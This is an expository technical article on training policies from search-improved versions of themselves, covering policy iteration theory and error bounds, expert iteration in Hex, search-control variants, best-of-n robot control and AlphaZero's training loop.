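# Training a policy on search-improved versions of itself, from expert iteration and AlphaZero to STaR and ReST

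## The training loop and what is guaranteed when it runs exactly

Some machine-learning systems produce the examples they learn from. Such a system uses extra computation to improve on its current behaviour, trains itself to produce the improved behaviour directly, and then repeats the process from there. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, finds better moves by exploring lines of play from the current position. STaR and ReST, two methods for language models, have the model write answers to a problem and train it on those that pass a test or score well. These methods resemble policy iteration, a standard procedure for computing optimal decisions when each choice affects later ones. Policy iteration is proven to reach the best possible policy, but the proof requires exact knowledge that no large system has. Many failures of larger systems occur because one of the proof's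 assumptions doesn't hold.

### Policies, values and the loop

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a available in a state s, such as a board position or a prompt. Actions earn numerical rewards; in a board game, the only reward may be the win or loss at the end. The value Vπ(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards under π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in s and following π thereafter. If a problem has no natural end, multiplying each reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, keeps the totals finite.

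The policy and its environment determine these values, but a learner rarely knows them. It instead uses estimates from simulated play or from a neural network that predicts results.

Each round of the loop has two steps. The improvement step uses the current policy to produce a target, which is a better distribution over actions or a better sample. The fitting step then uses supervised training to move the policy towards that target. A policy is a fixed point if another round leaves it unchanged. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes expert iteration, the version of the loop first applied to the board game Hex, as approximate policy iteration with an improvement step that looks several moves ahead. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) places AlphaZero in the same family and credits its success to a skilful mix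 of known ideas and great computing power.

A single state with three actions is enough to show most of what follows. The policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the action values are (0, 0, 1), so the expected value is 0.2. The best action is the one the policy likes least. Several improvement steps are possible:

| Improvement step | Target | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 |
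| Draw two actions, keep the better (ties go to the first drawn) | (0.40, 0.24, 0.36) | 0.36 |
| Multiply each probability by e to the power of the action value, then normalise | (0.372, 0.223, 0.405) | 0.405 |
| Greedy step: take the action with the highest value | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The 0.36 is the chance that at least one of two draws is the third action, 1 − 0.8². With ten draws it would be 0.89. Best-of-n, which draws n samples and keeps the best, therefore approaches the greedy step as n grows, provided the policy gives the best action nonzero probability.

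### Why exact policy iteration ends at an optimal policy

In the single-state example it is obvious that the target is better. With many states it is less so, because a new policy leads to states that the old one seldom reached, and the action values describe what happens when the old policy takes over after one move. The policy improvement theorem settles the matter. Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues (2024), in *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms*, state it for policies that randomise. Let π′ be a new policy such that, in every state s,

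Σₐ π′(a|s) Qπ(s, a) ≥ Vπ(s).

Then Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state, and if the first inequality is strict in any state, the second is strict in at least one. The condition covers only a single step under the new policy, measured with the old policy's values, but the conclusion holds for following the new policy at every step.

The proof replaces π with π′ one step at a time. By the condition, taking one action from π′ and then following π gives an expected total of at least Vπ(s). The condition also holds in the next state, so taking a second action from π′ cannot lower the expected total, and neither can a third. After n replacements, the part of the total that still depends on π has weight γ to the power n, which goes to zero as n grows. In a game with a last move, π′ chooses every action after finitely many replacements. In both cases, the expected total becomes the value of π′, which is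 therefore at least Vπ(s).

Exact policy iteration applies this repeatedly. It computes the current policy's values without error, switches in every state to an action with the highest action value, and starts again. With m states and k actions, there are k^m policies that always choose a single action in each state. A round can raise a state's value but never lower it, so the procedure never returns to a policy it has left, and it must stop because the number of policies is finite. It stops only when no action in any state has a higher action value than the policy's own choice. The values then satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, in which each state's value equals its highest action value, and the only solution to that equation is the optimal values. Exact policy iteration therefore cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy, although in a game like chess there are far too many policies for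 this argument to guarantee that it finishes quickly.

Much of this depends on the greedy step. Practical systems usually change the policy more gradually and keep some probability on every action. Oren and colleagues prove that a randomising policy can improve in every round, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and settle short of the optimum even with exact values. In the three-action example, suppose that an improvement step halves the distance between the third action's probability and 0.6 whenever that probability is below 0.6. The probability runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, so the policy improves every round but never passes 0.6. Oren and colleagues also show that the step used in Gumbel MuZero, a descendant of AlphaZero, can pass or fail their test for convergence depending on the choice of one scaling function.

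Having exact values matters even more. Oren and colleagues reserve the name "policy improvement operator" for a step that raises the true value, and call a step a "greedification operator" if it raises the expected value computed from the learner's estimates. The second property guarantees the first when the values are exact, but not when they are estimated. Suppose that the learner in the example believes the action values to be (0.6, 0, 0.5). The greedy step moves all probability to the first action, which raises the estimated value from 0.4 to 0.6 but lowers the true value from 0.2 to 0. The learner cannot detect this loss from its own estimates. Greedy selection also favours such mistakes, since an action with an inflated estimate is more likely to be chosen. Some improvement steps allow for uncertain estimates. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026)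 proves that its own such step converges, but the proof requires the errors to be unbiased, fresh in each round and eventually to vanish.

### How much a small error can cost

The classical result on policy iteration with errors is due to Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. Let the value estimate in each round be wrong by at most ε in any state, and let the improvement step choose greedily on those estimates. After enough rounds, the policy's value in its worst state falls short of the optimal value by at most

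2γε/(1−γ)².

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start from this bound. Its denominator can make it too large to be useful. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0198/0.0001 = 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100. Even a policy that earned nothing would fall short of the optimum by at most 100, so the bound rules out no policy.

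The bound contains the square of 1−γ because errors accumulate both within a round and across rounds. When the learner compares two actions, its estimates of where they lead can err by ε in opposite directions, so the action it chooses may be worse than the one it rejects by 2γε. A policy that makes this mistake at every step loses up to 2γε/(1−γ) in one round, which is 1.98 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The next round starts from this worse policy. It is guaranteed to close only a fraction 1−γ of the remaining gap to the optimum, here 1%, and it may add another loss of up to 1.98. The guaranteed gain and the possible new loss are equal when the total loss is 198. Guaranteeing a final loss of at most 1 would require estimates accurate to about 0.00005 in every state, on a scale that runs to 100.

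The bound cannot be improved in general, because Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis constructed a problem that attains it. Scherrer and Lesner work through this problem. The states form a chain numbered 1, 2, 3 and upwards. In state 1 the learner stays where it is and receives no reward. In every other state it can move down one place without penalty, or stay and incur a penalty. Moving down is always optimal, so the optimal value is 0 in every state. With the numbers above, the penalty for staying is 0.0198 in state 2 and rises towards 1.98 as the state number increases.

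Start policy iteration from the optimal policy. In the first round, let the estimate be 0.01 too low in state 1 and 0.01 too high in state 2. Staying in state 2 now looks exactly as good as leaving, and the tie can go the wrong way. The new policy stays in state 2 for ever and pays each time. Every state above it now leads down into a trap, so all of them have poor values. In the next round the improvement step repairs state 2. But the values in use still describe the old policy, with the trap in place, and a fresh pair of 0.01 errors in states 2 and 3 is enough to make staying in state 3, at a higher penalty, look no worse than moving down. The mistake climbs the chain one state per round and becomes more expensive as it goes. Its cost approaches 198, although no estimate is ever wrong by more than 0.01 and the learner began with a perfect policy. (The penalties exceed 1, which is why a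 loss of 198 is possible here.)

These errors are placed where they do the most harm. Scherrer and Lesner note a common belief that the bound is too pessimistic for practical problems, and Bertsekas reports that a few rounds often bring most of the eventual gain. This is encouraging, but it rests on experience rather than proof. Also, ε is the error in the worst state, so a network that predicts results well on average may still have a large ε because of a handful of unusual positions.

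If the policies converge, the bound on the loss is much smaller, at 2γε/(1−γ), or 1.98 in the running example. Scherrer and Lesner obtain nearly the same bound without requiring convergence by having the learner cycle through many of its past policies instead of using only the latest.

When values are approximate, however, the policies may never settle. Bertsekas explains why by dividing the space of value-estimate parameters into regions, one for each greedy policy. Evaluating a policy yields new parameters, and the region they fall in determines the next policy. If evaluating policy A gives parameters in B's region, and evaluating B gives parameters in A's region, the loop alternates between A and B forever. Longer cycles are also possible, as is "chattering", in which the parameters converge to a point on a boundary while the policy keeps switching between those on either side. Such oscillation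 occurs in problems with as few as two states. The policies in the cycle are not guaranteed to be good, and often there is no way to check whether they are.

### What the fitting step can undo

So far we have assumed that the learner can adopt any policy the improvement step proposes. In practice, a neural network can represent only some policies, and training finds only some of those. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) therefore splits each round into two operations. An improvement operator maps the policy to a better one, and then a projection operator finds the closest policy the learner can reach. "Closest" usually means having the smallest KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which ordinary supervised training minimises when the improved policy is the target. The policy improvement theorem covers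 only the improvement operator, so the projection can cancel the gain or even leave the policy worse than it was before the round.

For example, say two situations, A and B, are equally common, and the policy cannot tell them apart, so it must use the same probabilities in both. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. In B, going left earns nothing and going right earns 0.1. A policy that goes left nine times in ten earns 0.455 on average. The greedy target, left in A and right in B, would earn 0.55. The closest the policy can get to that target is going left half the time, which earns only 0.275. So training on a target that was better than the old policy made the policy much worse. Always going left would earn 0.5, the most this policy can achieve, but it is not a fixed point, because another round of training would pull the policy away from it.

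The problem is how the two steps are paired. The greedy target records which action is better in each situation but not by how much, so a difference of a tenth of a point in B counts as much as a whole point in A. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this with a different pairing. Their improvement step multiplies each action's probability by its action value, and their fitting step weights each situation by how often it occurs and by its value under the current policy. They prove that, if the values are exact and positive, any policy closer to the target than the current one, by this weighted measure, has a higher expected return, so fitting can stop before the policy reaches the target. In the case of A and B, one round of their method raises the probability of going left from 0.9 to about 0.99 and the average earnings to 0.495.

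They also tested a mismatched improvement step and projection in a maze of four rooms. The agent started in one corner and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Its policy used the same four probabilities, for up, down, left and right, on every square. A more aggressive improvement step, which put extra emphasis on high values, sped up early learning, but with the usual KL projection the agent then settled on an inferior policy. With a projection that matched the step, or with an emphasis that faded over time, learning was fast and reached the optimum. The maze is tiny, the policy unusually limited and the calculations exact, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it affects large networks. A network with millions of parameters can tell most situations apart, though it still has to share those parameters among them.

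The same analysis explains why a chain of supervised training steps differs from one long supervised training run. Within a round, the situations and targets stay fixed, and the loss falls as usual. By the end of the round, the policy has changed, so it visits different situations and its actions have different values. The next improvement step therefore yields a different target. Because the losses in rounds ten and eleven measure distances to different targets over different situations, comparing them reveals little about progress. A loss of zero shows only that the policy already reproduces its own improved version, which happens when the policy is optimal but also when the improvement step has stopped finding anything better. Expected return could serve as a constant measure of progress, but the loop does not optimise it directly, and it rises from round to round only under conditions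 like those that Ghosh and colleagues set out.

### Three ways in which a target depends on the learner

In this training loop, the current policy can influence its own targets through the situations it visits, the candidates it proposes and the scores that rank them. In ordinary supervised learning, both the inputs and the targets come from outside the learner.

A learner that gathers experience by acting sees only the states its policy leads to. Bertsekas calls the resulting problem inadequate exploration. States that are unlikely under the current policy contribute few samples, so their value estimates may be highly inaccurate, and the improvement step relies on those estimates. The problem is worst when actions have deterministic outcomes, as in most board games, because a nearly deterministic policy then reaches very few states. Adding randomness to the play or starting from varied positions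 helps. Ghosh and colleagues show that the learner's own policy is not, in general, the best source of training situations; samples from an optimal policy would be better, but the learner doesn't have one.

An improvement step can select only from the candidates it considers. In the three-action example, two draws from the policy miss the only good action 64 per cent of the time. If that action's probability were 0.01 instead of 0.2, they would miss it 98 per cent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues show that when a step reweights whole courses of action by their returns, the gain in expected value equals the variance of the returns divided by their mean. In the example, the gain is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8, which raises the expected value from 0.2 to 1. If a policy almost always does the same thing with the same result, the gain is close to zero, even if that result is poor. The possible gain therefore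 depends on the policy's coverage, which is the probability it gives to good actions.

The learner provides the scores when its own value network or its own judgement ranks the candidates. The false estimates (0.6, 0, 0.5) that turned an improvement into a loss were scores of this kind. Scores can instead come from a known answer, the rules of a game or a proof checker, and the starting situations can come from a fixed set of problems, but the candidates still come from the policy.

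An error that enters in one of these ways can persist because of the others. If the value estimate for a good action is too low, the improvement step lowers that action's probability. The policy then proposes the action less often and seldom reaches the states that follow it, so the learner gathers little of the experience that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy tries the action often, and the results can expose the error as long as the scores come from real outcomes and not from the same faulty estimate.

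## Expert iteration in the board game Hex

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, in which a neural network, called the apprentice, learns to reproduce targets supplied by a tree search, called the expert. DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, and other researchers have since used it to train theorem provers.

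*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* tested expert iteration on Hex, a two-player game on a board of hexagonal cells. Players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell. Black tries to join the north and south edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to join west and east. A chain that joins one pair of edges blocks the other pair, so only one player can win. The rules are simple enough for a computer to play a random game to the end very quickly. All the experiments used a 9×9 board, smaller than the 11×11 and 13×13 boards usual in tournaments.

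### Plain Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses a move by simulating many games from the current position, 10,000 of them in most of these experiments. It stores the positions it has examined in a tree. For each move a from a position s, it records n(s, a), the number of simulations that tried the move, and r(s, a), the total reward from those simulations. Here a win counts 1 and a loss 0. The number of visits to the position itself is n(s). Each simulation has four stages:

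1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c√(log n(s)/n(s, a)), known as the UCT formula.
2. **Expansion.** When the chosen move leads to a position outside the tree, the search adds that position.
3. **Rollout.** From there, both sides play random moves until someone wins.
4. **Backup.** The search adds the result to the totals of every move it took on the way down.

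The first term of the formula is the move's average result so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the search has tried rarely, and the constant c sets its size. Suppose that c is 0.25, the value in the plain search, and that the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has won 44 of 80 simulations and another has won 10 of 20. Their averages are 0.55 and 0.50, but with the bonus they score 0.61 and 0.62, so the search tries the second move next. If that move keeps losing, its average falls and the search returns to the first. After the last simulation, the program plays the move that it tried most often. (The searches in the paper also used RAVE, a technique that gives a move some credit when it appears later in a simulation, because a good cell in Hex is often good at several points in the game.)

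Plain MCTS needs no knowledge beyond the rules, but it starts every search from scratch, without using results from similar positions. A neural network can generalize that knowledge across positions.

### The algorithm

In each round of expert iteration, the current network plays games against itself to generate positions. The search then produces a target for each position. Supervised training fits a new network to these targets, and the new network guides the search in the next round.

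The network guides the search through an extra term in the UCT formula, w π(a|s)/(n(s, a) + 1), where π(a|s) is the network's probability for the move and w is 100. If the network gives a move a probability of one half, the term is worth 25 after one visit, 0.5 after 99 and 0.005 after 9,999. The average results of simulated games lie between 0 and 1, so the network's term dominates early in the search but later has little effect compared with those results, which allows the search to correct the network.

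The bonus for rarely tried moves is infinite for a move with no visits, so the search tries every legal move from the current position at least once, however low its probability under the network. But one trial is weak evidence, and a move that loses it would rarely get a second against moves that win half the time. With the guided search's c of 0.05, and leaving RAVE aside, such a move would score about 0.15 plus a small term from the network, even after 10,000 simulations.

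A round of this procedure isn't guaranteed to make the player stronger, because the search relies on estimates. AlphaGo Zero's developers had each new version play the old one and kept the new version only if it won. Anthony and colleagues left out this test, which would have taken too much computation, and report that they didn't need it.

### The chosen move or the visit counts

A search produces a move, but it also records how often it tried the alternatives. Anthony and colleagues compared two targets. The first is the chosen move a*, the one with the most visits, for which the training loss is

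−log π(a*|s).

The second is the whole distribution of visit counts, with the loss

−Σₐ (n(s, a)/n(s)) log π(a|s).

Two networks were trained on the same 100,000 positions, one on the moves the search chose and the other on the search's visit counts. The first failed to predict the search's move in 47.0 per cent of positions, and the second in 47.7 per cent. Yet the second was stronger by 50±13 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 50 means an expected score of about 57 per cent. Both networks always played their most probable move in these games, so the difference did not come from one of them playing more randomly.

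The explanation is that an error rate counts harmless and disastrous prediction errors the same. For example, two positions might each have two legal moves, with visits split 5,100 to 4,900 in the first and 9,500 to 500 in the second. The nearly even split usually means that the moves are about equally good. If a network gives every move a probability of one half, its loss on the chosen-move target is 0.69 in both positions, so training corrects both equally strongly. On the visit-count target, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by 0.0002 in the first position and by 0.49 in the second, so training concentrates on the second position, where the choice matters.

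Like the greedy target in the example of situations A and B, the chosen move doesn't show how much better one action is than another. Visit counts restore some of this information, but only indirectly, because they measure how often the search tried each move rather than how much worse a mistake would be. They also suit the next round better, because the next search uses the network's probabilities for all moves, including those the present search never chose.

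### Why the positions come from the network's own play

Expert iteration takes its method of choosing training positions from research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. The obvious method, training on recordings of the expert, can fail for a reason explained in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and a task takes T steps. One error may take the learner into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no training and may keep making errors until the task ends. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow like T²ε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 50 steps, the bound allows 25 mistakes per task, compared with an expected 0.5 if errors did not compound.

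Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data gathered so far. The learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the situations the learners have visited, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over training only on the expert's own demonstrations.

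Anthony and colleagues first used DAgger with plain 10,000-simulation MCTS as a fixed expert. The initial 100,000 positions came from games between shorter searches of 1,000 simulations, with one position taken per game to avoid near-duplicates. The trained network then played games that supplied three more batches of 100,000 positions, which the expert labelled. This raised the network's strength by 120 Elo. Some of the gain must come from having four times as much data, but no comparison network was trained on 400,000 positions from the original source.

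The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even match. The network chose each move in a single forward pass, while the search ran 10,000 simulations per move. Other researchers had earlier trained a network to imitate MCTS in Atari games, but it performed much worse than the search, even with 800,000 training examples.

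If the expert stays fixed, expert iteration with accumulated data is the same as DAgger. DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with that fixed expert, so it doesn't cover whether the expert itself will keep improving. Expert iteration depends on the search for that improvement.

### Results against plain search, REINFORCE and MoHex

In the first round of improvement, the network-guided search won 97 per cent of its games against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but this matters little, because doubling the simulations of plain MCTS gave it a win rate of only 56 per cent.

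The main comparison was with REINFORCE, a method that uses no search. It plays complete games, then makes the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's moves less probable. Both methods started from the same pretrained network and had five training runs each. Expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level. It improved in every round, with little difference between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this stability to the search, which examines several replies to each move and so does not tailor its plans to the current opponent. They measured training time by the number of network evaluations, which somewhat favors expert iteration because it leaves out the random rollouts. The comparison is also limited because REINFORCE is among the simplest methods of its kind.

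They also compared ways to organise the rounds. The batch version created 243,000 new examples in each of three rounds and discarded the old ones. An online version added 24,300 examples per round and trained on the most recent 243,000, so the network and the search could improve ten times as often for the same amount of searching. This online version did substantially better than the batch version. A second online version, which kept all its data and enlarged the set by 10 per cent per round, seemed slightly better still.

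Longer runs also used a value network, which predicts the winner from a position, and averaged its estimates with the rollout results. Generating its training data from games between searches would have taken too much compute, so the data came from games that the apprentice network played against itself. The value network therefore estimated how positions would turn out under the apprentice's current policy rather than under the search, as policy iteration requires. The value network improved the search, which soon produced a better apprentice. Late in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the full searches from earlier rounds.

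The final program played MoHex 1.0, a Hex program that uses a hand-built theorem prover to eliminate bad moves. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. Expert iteration began with only the rules of Hex and used 10,000 simulations per move throughout.

| Setting for MoHex 1.0 | Games won by expert iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% |
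| 4 seconds per move, with endgame solver | 55.6% |

MoHex took more than six times as long per move in the last two matches, but MoHex 1.0 was not the strongest version. An early draft of the paper named the opponent as MoHex 2.0, an error that Anthony and colleagues traced to out-of-date documentation. They put version 2.0 about 250 Elo ahead of 1.0 on an 11×11 board and usually a little less on smaller ones. A score of 75.3 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo, so MoHex 2.0 might well have won. They claim only that their program was competitive with the best. The training curves were still rising when the experiment ended, so the program had not reached a fixed point of the loop, and the experiment doesn't show where one would lie.

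A later program beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9×9 board. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony and colleagues replaced tree search with a method that briefly retrains part of the network on simulated games from the current position. Expert iteration with this method as the expert produced a player that won 375 games to 273, using 800 simulations per move to MoHex's 10,000.

### Changing the training positions

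Positions from the learner's own games are the relevant ones for imitation, but they may be too narrow for finding improvements. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and varies its moves mainly in the first few turns. It therefore trains little on many positions deep in the game, although the search must evaluate them. Their method, Go-Exploit, starts some games from positions drawn at random from an archive of earlier positions. It learned more from a given amount of training than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. One reason is that games started partway through are shorter, so they yield more independent results for training the value network.

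Random restarts seem to help less as training goes on. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because a good player has already mastered most of the positions in the archive. They restart instead from positions with high regret, where the search's evaluations from that point to the end of the game differed most from the actual result. Half the games in their experiments began at such positions. On an 11×11 Hex board, the method finished 84 Elo ahead of AlphaZero and 122 ahead of Go-Exploit. Against MoHex, it won 91.1 per cent of games, Go-Exploit 89.2 and AlphaZero 83.6. The ranking of the two older methods is therefore uncertain. Tsai and colleagues trained each method only twice on each board game.

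In Hex, much of the error remained after practice. The average regret of the stored positions fell from 0.848 when they entered the store to 0.657 when they left it. In 9×9 Go, the method raised an already strong network's win rate against the open-source program KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent, while further training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made no meaningful difference.

Seeking out difficult positions can also do harm. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, tested three changes to expert iteration across 14 board games. The simplest change worked best. It gave each game equal total weight in training, so that long games did not dominate because they contain more positions. (Taking one position per game, as in the original Hex experiments, has the same effect but discards the other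 positions.) Revisiting stored examples on which the learned policy and the search disagreed helped slightly early in training. The third change trained a separate policy to steer games towards such disagreements, and on average it made the players weaker. The experiments were small, using simple linear policies and 200 training games per run.

The steering policy may have failed where restarts from high-regret positions succeeded because it chose a tenth of the moves in every game. Those moves were meant to reach disagreements rather than to win, so they could spoil the play that followed. A restart changes only the starting position, and play then continues normally. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a similar system. It starts half its games from archived positions, favoring those where the search substantially corrected the network's value estimate, and in each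 restarted game it explores a plausible move that was not played in the original.

### Two limits on the speed of learning

Anthony and colleagues identify two quantities that control how fast expert iteration learns. The first is the gap in strength between the network and the search it guides, which limits how much the next network can gain by imitating the search. The second is the fraction of this gap that training closes. If the search is 200 Elo stronger than the network and training closes three quarters of the gap, the network gains 150 Elo in that round.

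The gap between the search and the network alone shrinks as the network improves. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony and colleagues measured how much stronger an MCTS of 800 simulations was than the network alone at three points in one training run. The advantage was 481 Elo near the start, 244 halfway through and 171 at the end, though the comparison is approximate because each figure comes from a separate tournament. The search was still stronger at the end, but the network had less to learn from it in each round.

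A better search widens the gap, and the benefit accumulates over rounds. In the same experiments, a search that retrained part of the network was on average about 65 Elo stronger than a simpler one that kept its simulation policy fixed. After a full training run with each, the player trained with the stronger search was 55 Elo above MoHex 2.0, and the player trained with the simpler one was 280 below it. This difference of 335 Elo is far more than the choice of search at playing time would explain. But a stronger search that is also slower leaves time for fewer rounds, and beyond some point a weaker, faster search trains a better player.

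### Best-of-100 search in robot control

Both limits appear in a recent descendant of the Hex algorithm. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm in a two-dimensional simulation to unload four boxes from a truck within 80 seconds. The policy is a diffusion model, which generates a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point.

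Best-of-100 selection replaces tree search. The policy proposes 100 movement sequences, and a simulator runs the first 20 time steps of each and discards any that fail. It ranks the rest by the reward earned so far plus a value network's estimate of the reward still to come. The robot carries out the best one, and the process repeats. Each round collects demonstrations from 1,000 new loading problems, and both networks train on them. Because the search controls the robot, the training situations are those the search leads to, whereas in Hex they come from the network acting without search.

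The outcome depended heavily on the starting policy. The original demonstrations came from a motion planner that could solve most situations in several ways, for example by grasping a different box first. One starting policy learned from a single planned action per situation and tended to propose variations on one plan. A second learned from the same total number of examples, but with ten actions for each of fewer situations. Best-of-100 can choose only among the policy's own proposals, whereas the search in Hex tries every legal move at least once. With the first policy, the success rate rose over the rounds, but the robot unloaded hardly any more boxes per hour. Chia and colleagues conclude that the candidates were too alike for selection to find much improvement. The second policy, whose proposals were more varied, improved in both success rate and speed.

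Even so, its success rate fell a little in the later rounds. Chia and colleagues blame imperfect fitting and shrinking variety, since only the original demonstrations included several actions per situation. They also tried to add variety by injecting noise inside the narrow policy whenever it proposed movements. This helped a single search find workable plans, but over repeated rounds success and speed declined and the robot's movements grew jerkier. Presumably the policy learned to reproduce the imprecise movements the noise had caused.

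## AlphaZero and the search counts it learns from

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero run the loop from the Hex experiments on a far larger scale. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned Go from the rules and its own games. AlphaZero followed two months later and used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. In both programs, a neural network learns to reproduce how often a tree search tried each move. These counts approximate the policy that maximizes the search value minus a penalty for departing from the current policy.

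### How the search divides its simulations

The network takes a position s and outputs a probability π(a|s) for each move a and a value v, which predicts the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search has the same stages as in Hex, except that when a simulation reaches a new position, it uses the network's value for that position as the result instead of playing a random game. Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that tried move a in position s, from the point of view of the player to move.

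At each position in the tree, the search takes the move with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT:

Q(s, a) + k π(a|s) √n(s) / (1 + n(s, a)).

Here n(s, a) and n(s) are visit counts, as before, and k is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried.

An untried move had an infinite bonus in Hex, but under PUCT its bonus is finite. Suppose that k is 1.25 and the network gives a move a probability of 0.001. If the search hasn't tried the move after 800 simulations, its bonus is only 0.035. Untried moves commonly start with an average value of zero, so if another move averages 0.1 throughout, the search won't try this one in those 800 simulations, however good it is.

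To reduce this risk, the program adds noise at the root, the position where it must choose a move. It replaces each probability π(a|s) with 0.75 π(a|s) + 0.25 η(a), where η is a random distribution over the moves, drawn again for each search. If η gives the neglected move a share of 0.2, its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.051, which is enough for the search to try it. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how evenly the noise spreads over the moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set this parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, with the lowest value for Go because it has the most legal moves. With such small values, most of the noise falls on a few moves in each search. The program adds no noise deeper in the tree, so the search can still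 miss an unlikely reply several moves ahead.

### What the network learns from a game

AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move in training. It then draws its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, which adds variety to the games. In matches, it always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero drew moves at random in this way for the first 30 moves of each training game, then played the most visited move.

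When the game ends, the program labels every position with the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the combined loss

(z − v)² − Σₐ (n(s, a)/n(s)) log π(a|s),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term fits the value to the result of the game. The second is the visit-count loss from the Hex experiments. Both outputs come from one network, so each position trains the policy and the value together.

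Unlike the value network in Hex, AlphaZero's value estimate is trained on games in which search chooses both players' moves, so it predicts how a position turns out under the improved policy. Exploration also biases this prediction. If a player in a winning position loses because of a random weak move, the winning position enters the training data as a loss. Trudeau and Bowling list this bias among the problems that their restarts from archived positions should reduce.

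The rules determine the game results, but the scores inside the search come mostly from the network's own value estimates. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging these estimates makes their errors tolerable, because errors tend to cancel over a large subtree. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess programs, carries the largest errors up to the root. Their argument works for errors that differ from position to position. But if the network overrates every position that contains a certain pattern by 0.2, the average over a hundred such positions is still 0.2 too high.

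### The gate that AlphaZero dropped

AlphaGo Zero trained in distinct rounds. The best network so far generated all the games, and a newly trained network replaced it only after winning at least 55 per cent of a 400-game match, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo. A new network of equal strength would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

Training does not guarantee that a new network is stronger, so the gate tests for improvement, but only against one opponent. If both networks share a weakness, their games may never reveal it. Researchers later beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting weaknesses of this kind.

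AlphaZero has no gate. It updates a single network continually and always uses the latest version to generate games. This removes the need for evaluation matches and lets improvements reach the training data sooner, as in the online version of the Hex algorithm, but harmful updates reach the data just as quickly. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Training can therefore succeed without a gate, but the match doesn't isolate the gate's effect because the programs differed in other ways. For instance, only AlphaGo Zero trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position.

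### Strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 100-game matches against Stockfish and Elmo, then among the strongest programs for chess and shogi. Each side had one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) | 60 | – | 40 |

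AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its network must have directed the search efficiently. Training took a lot of computation. The chess program learned from 44 million games in nine hours, and 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated them.

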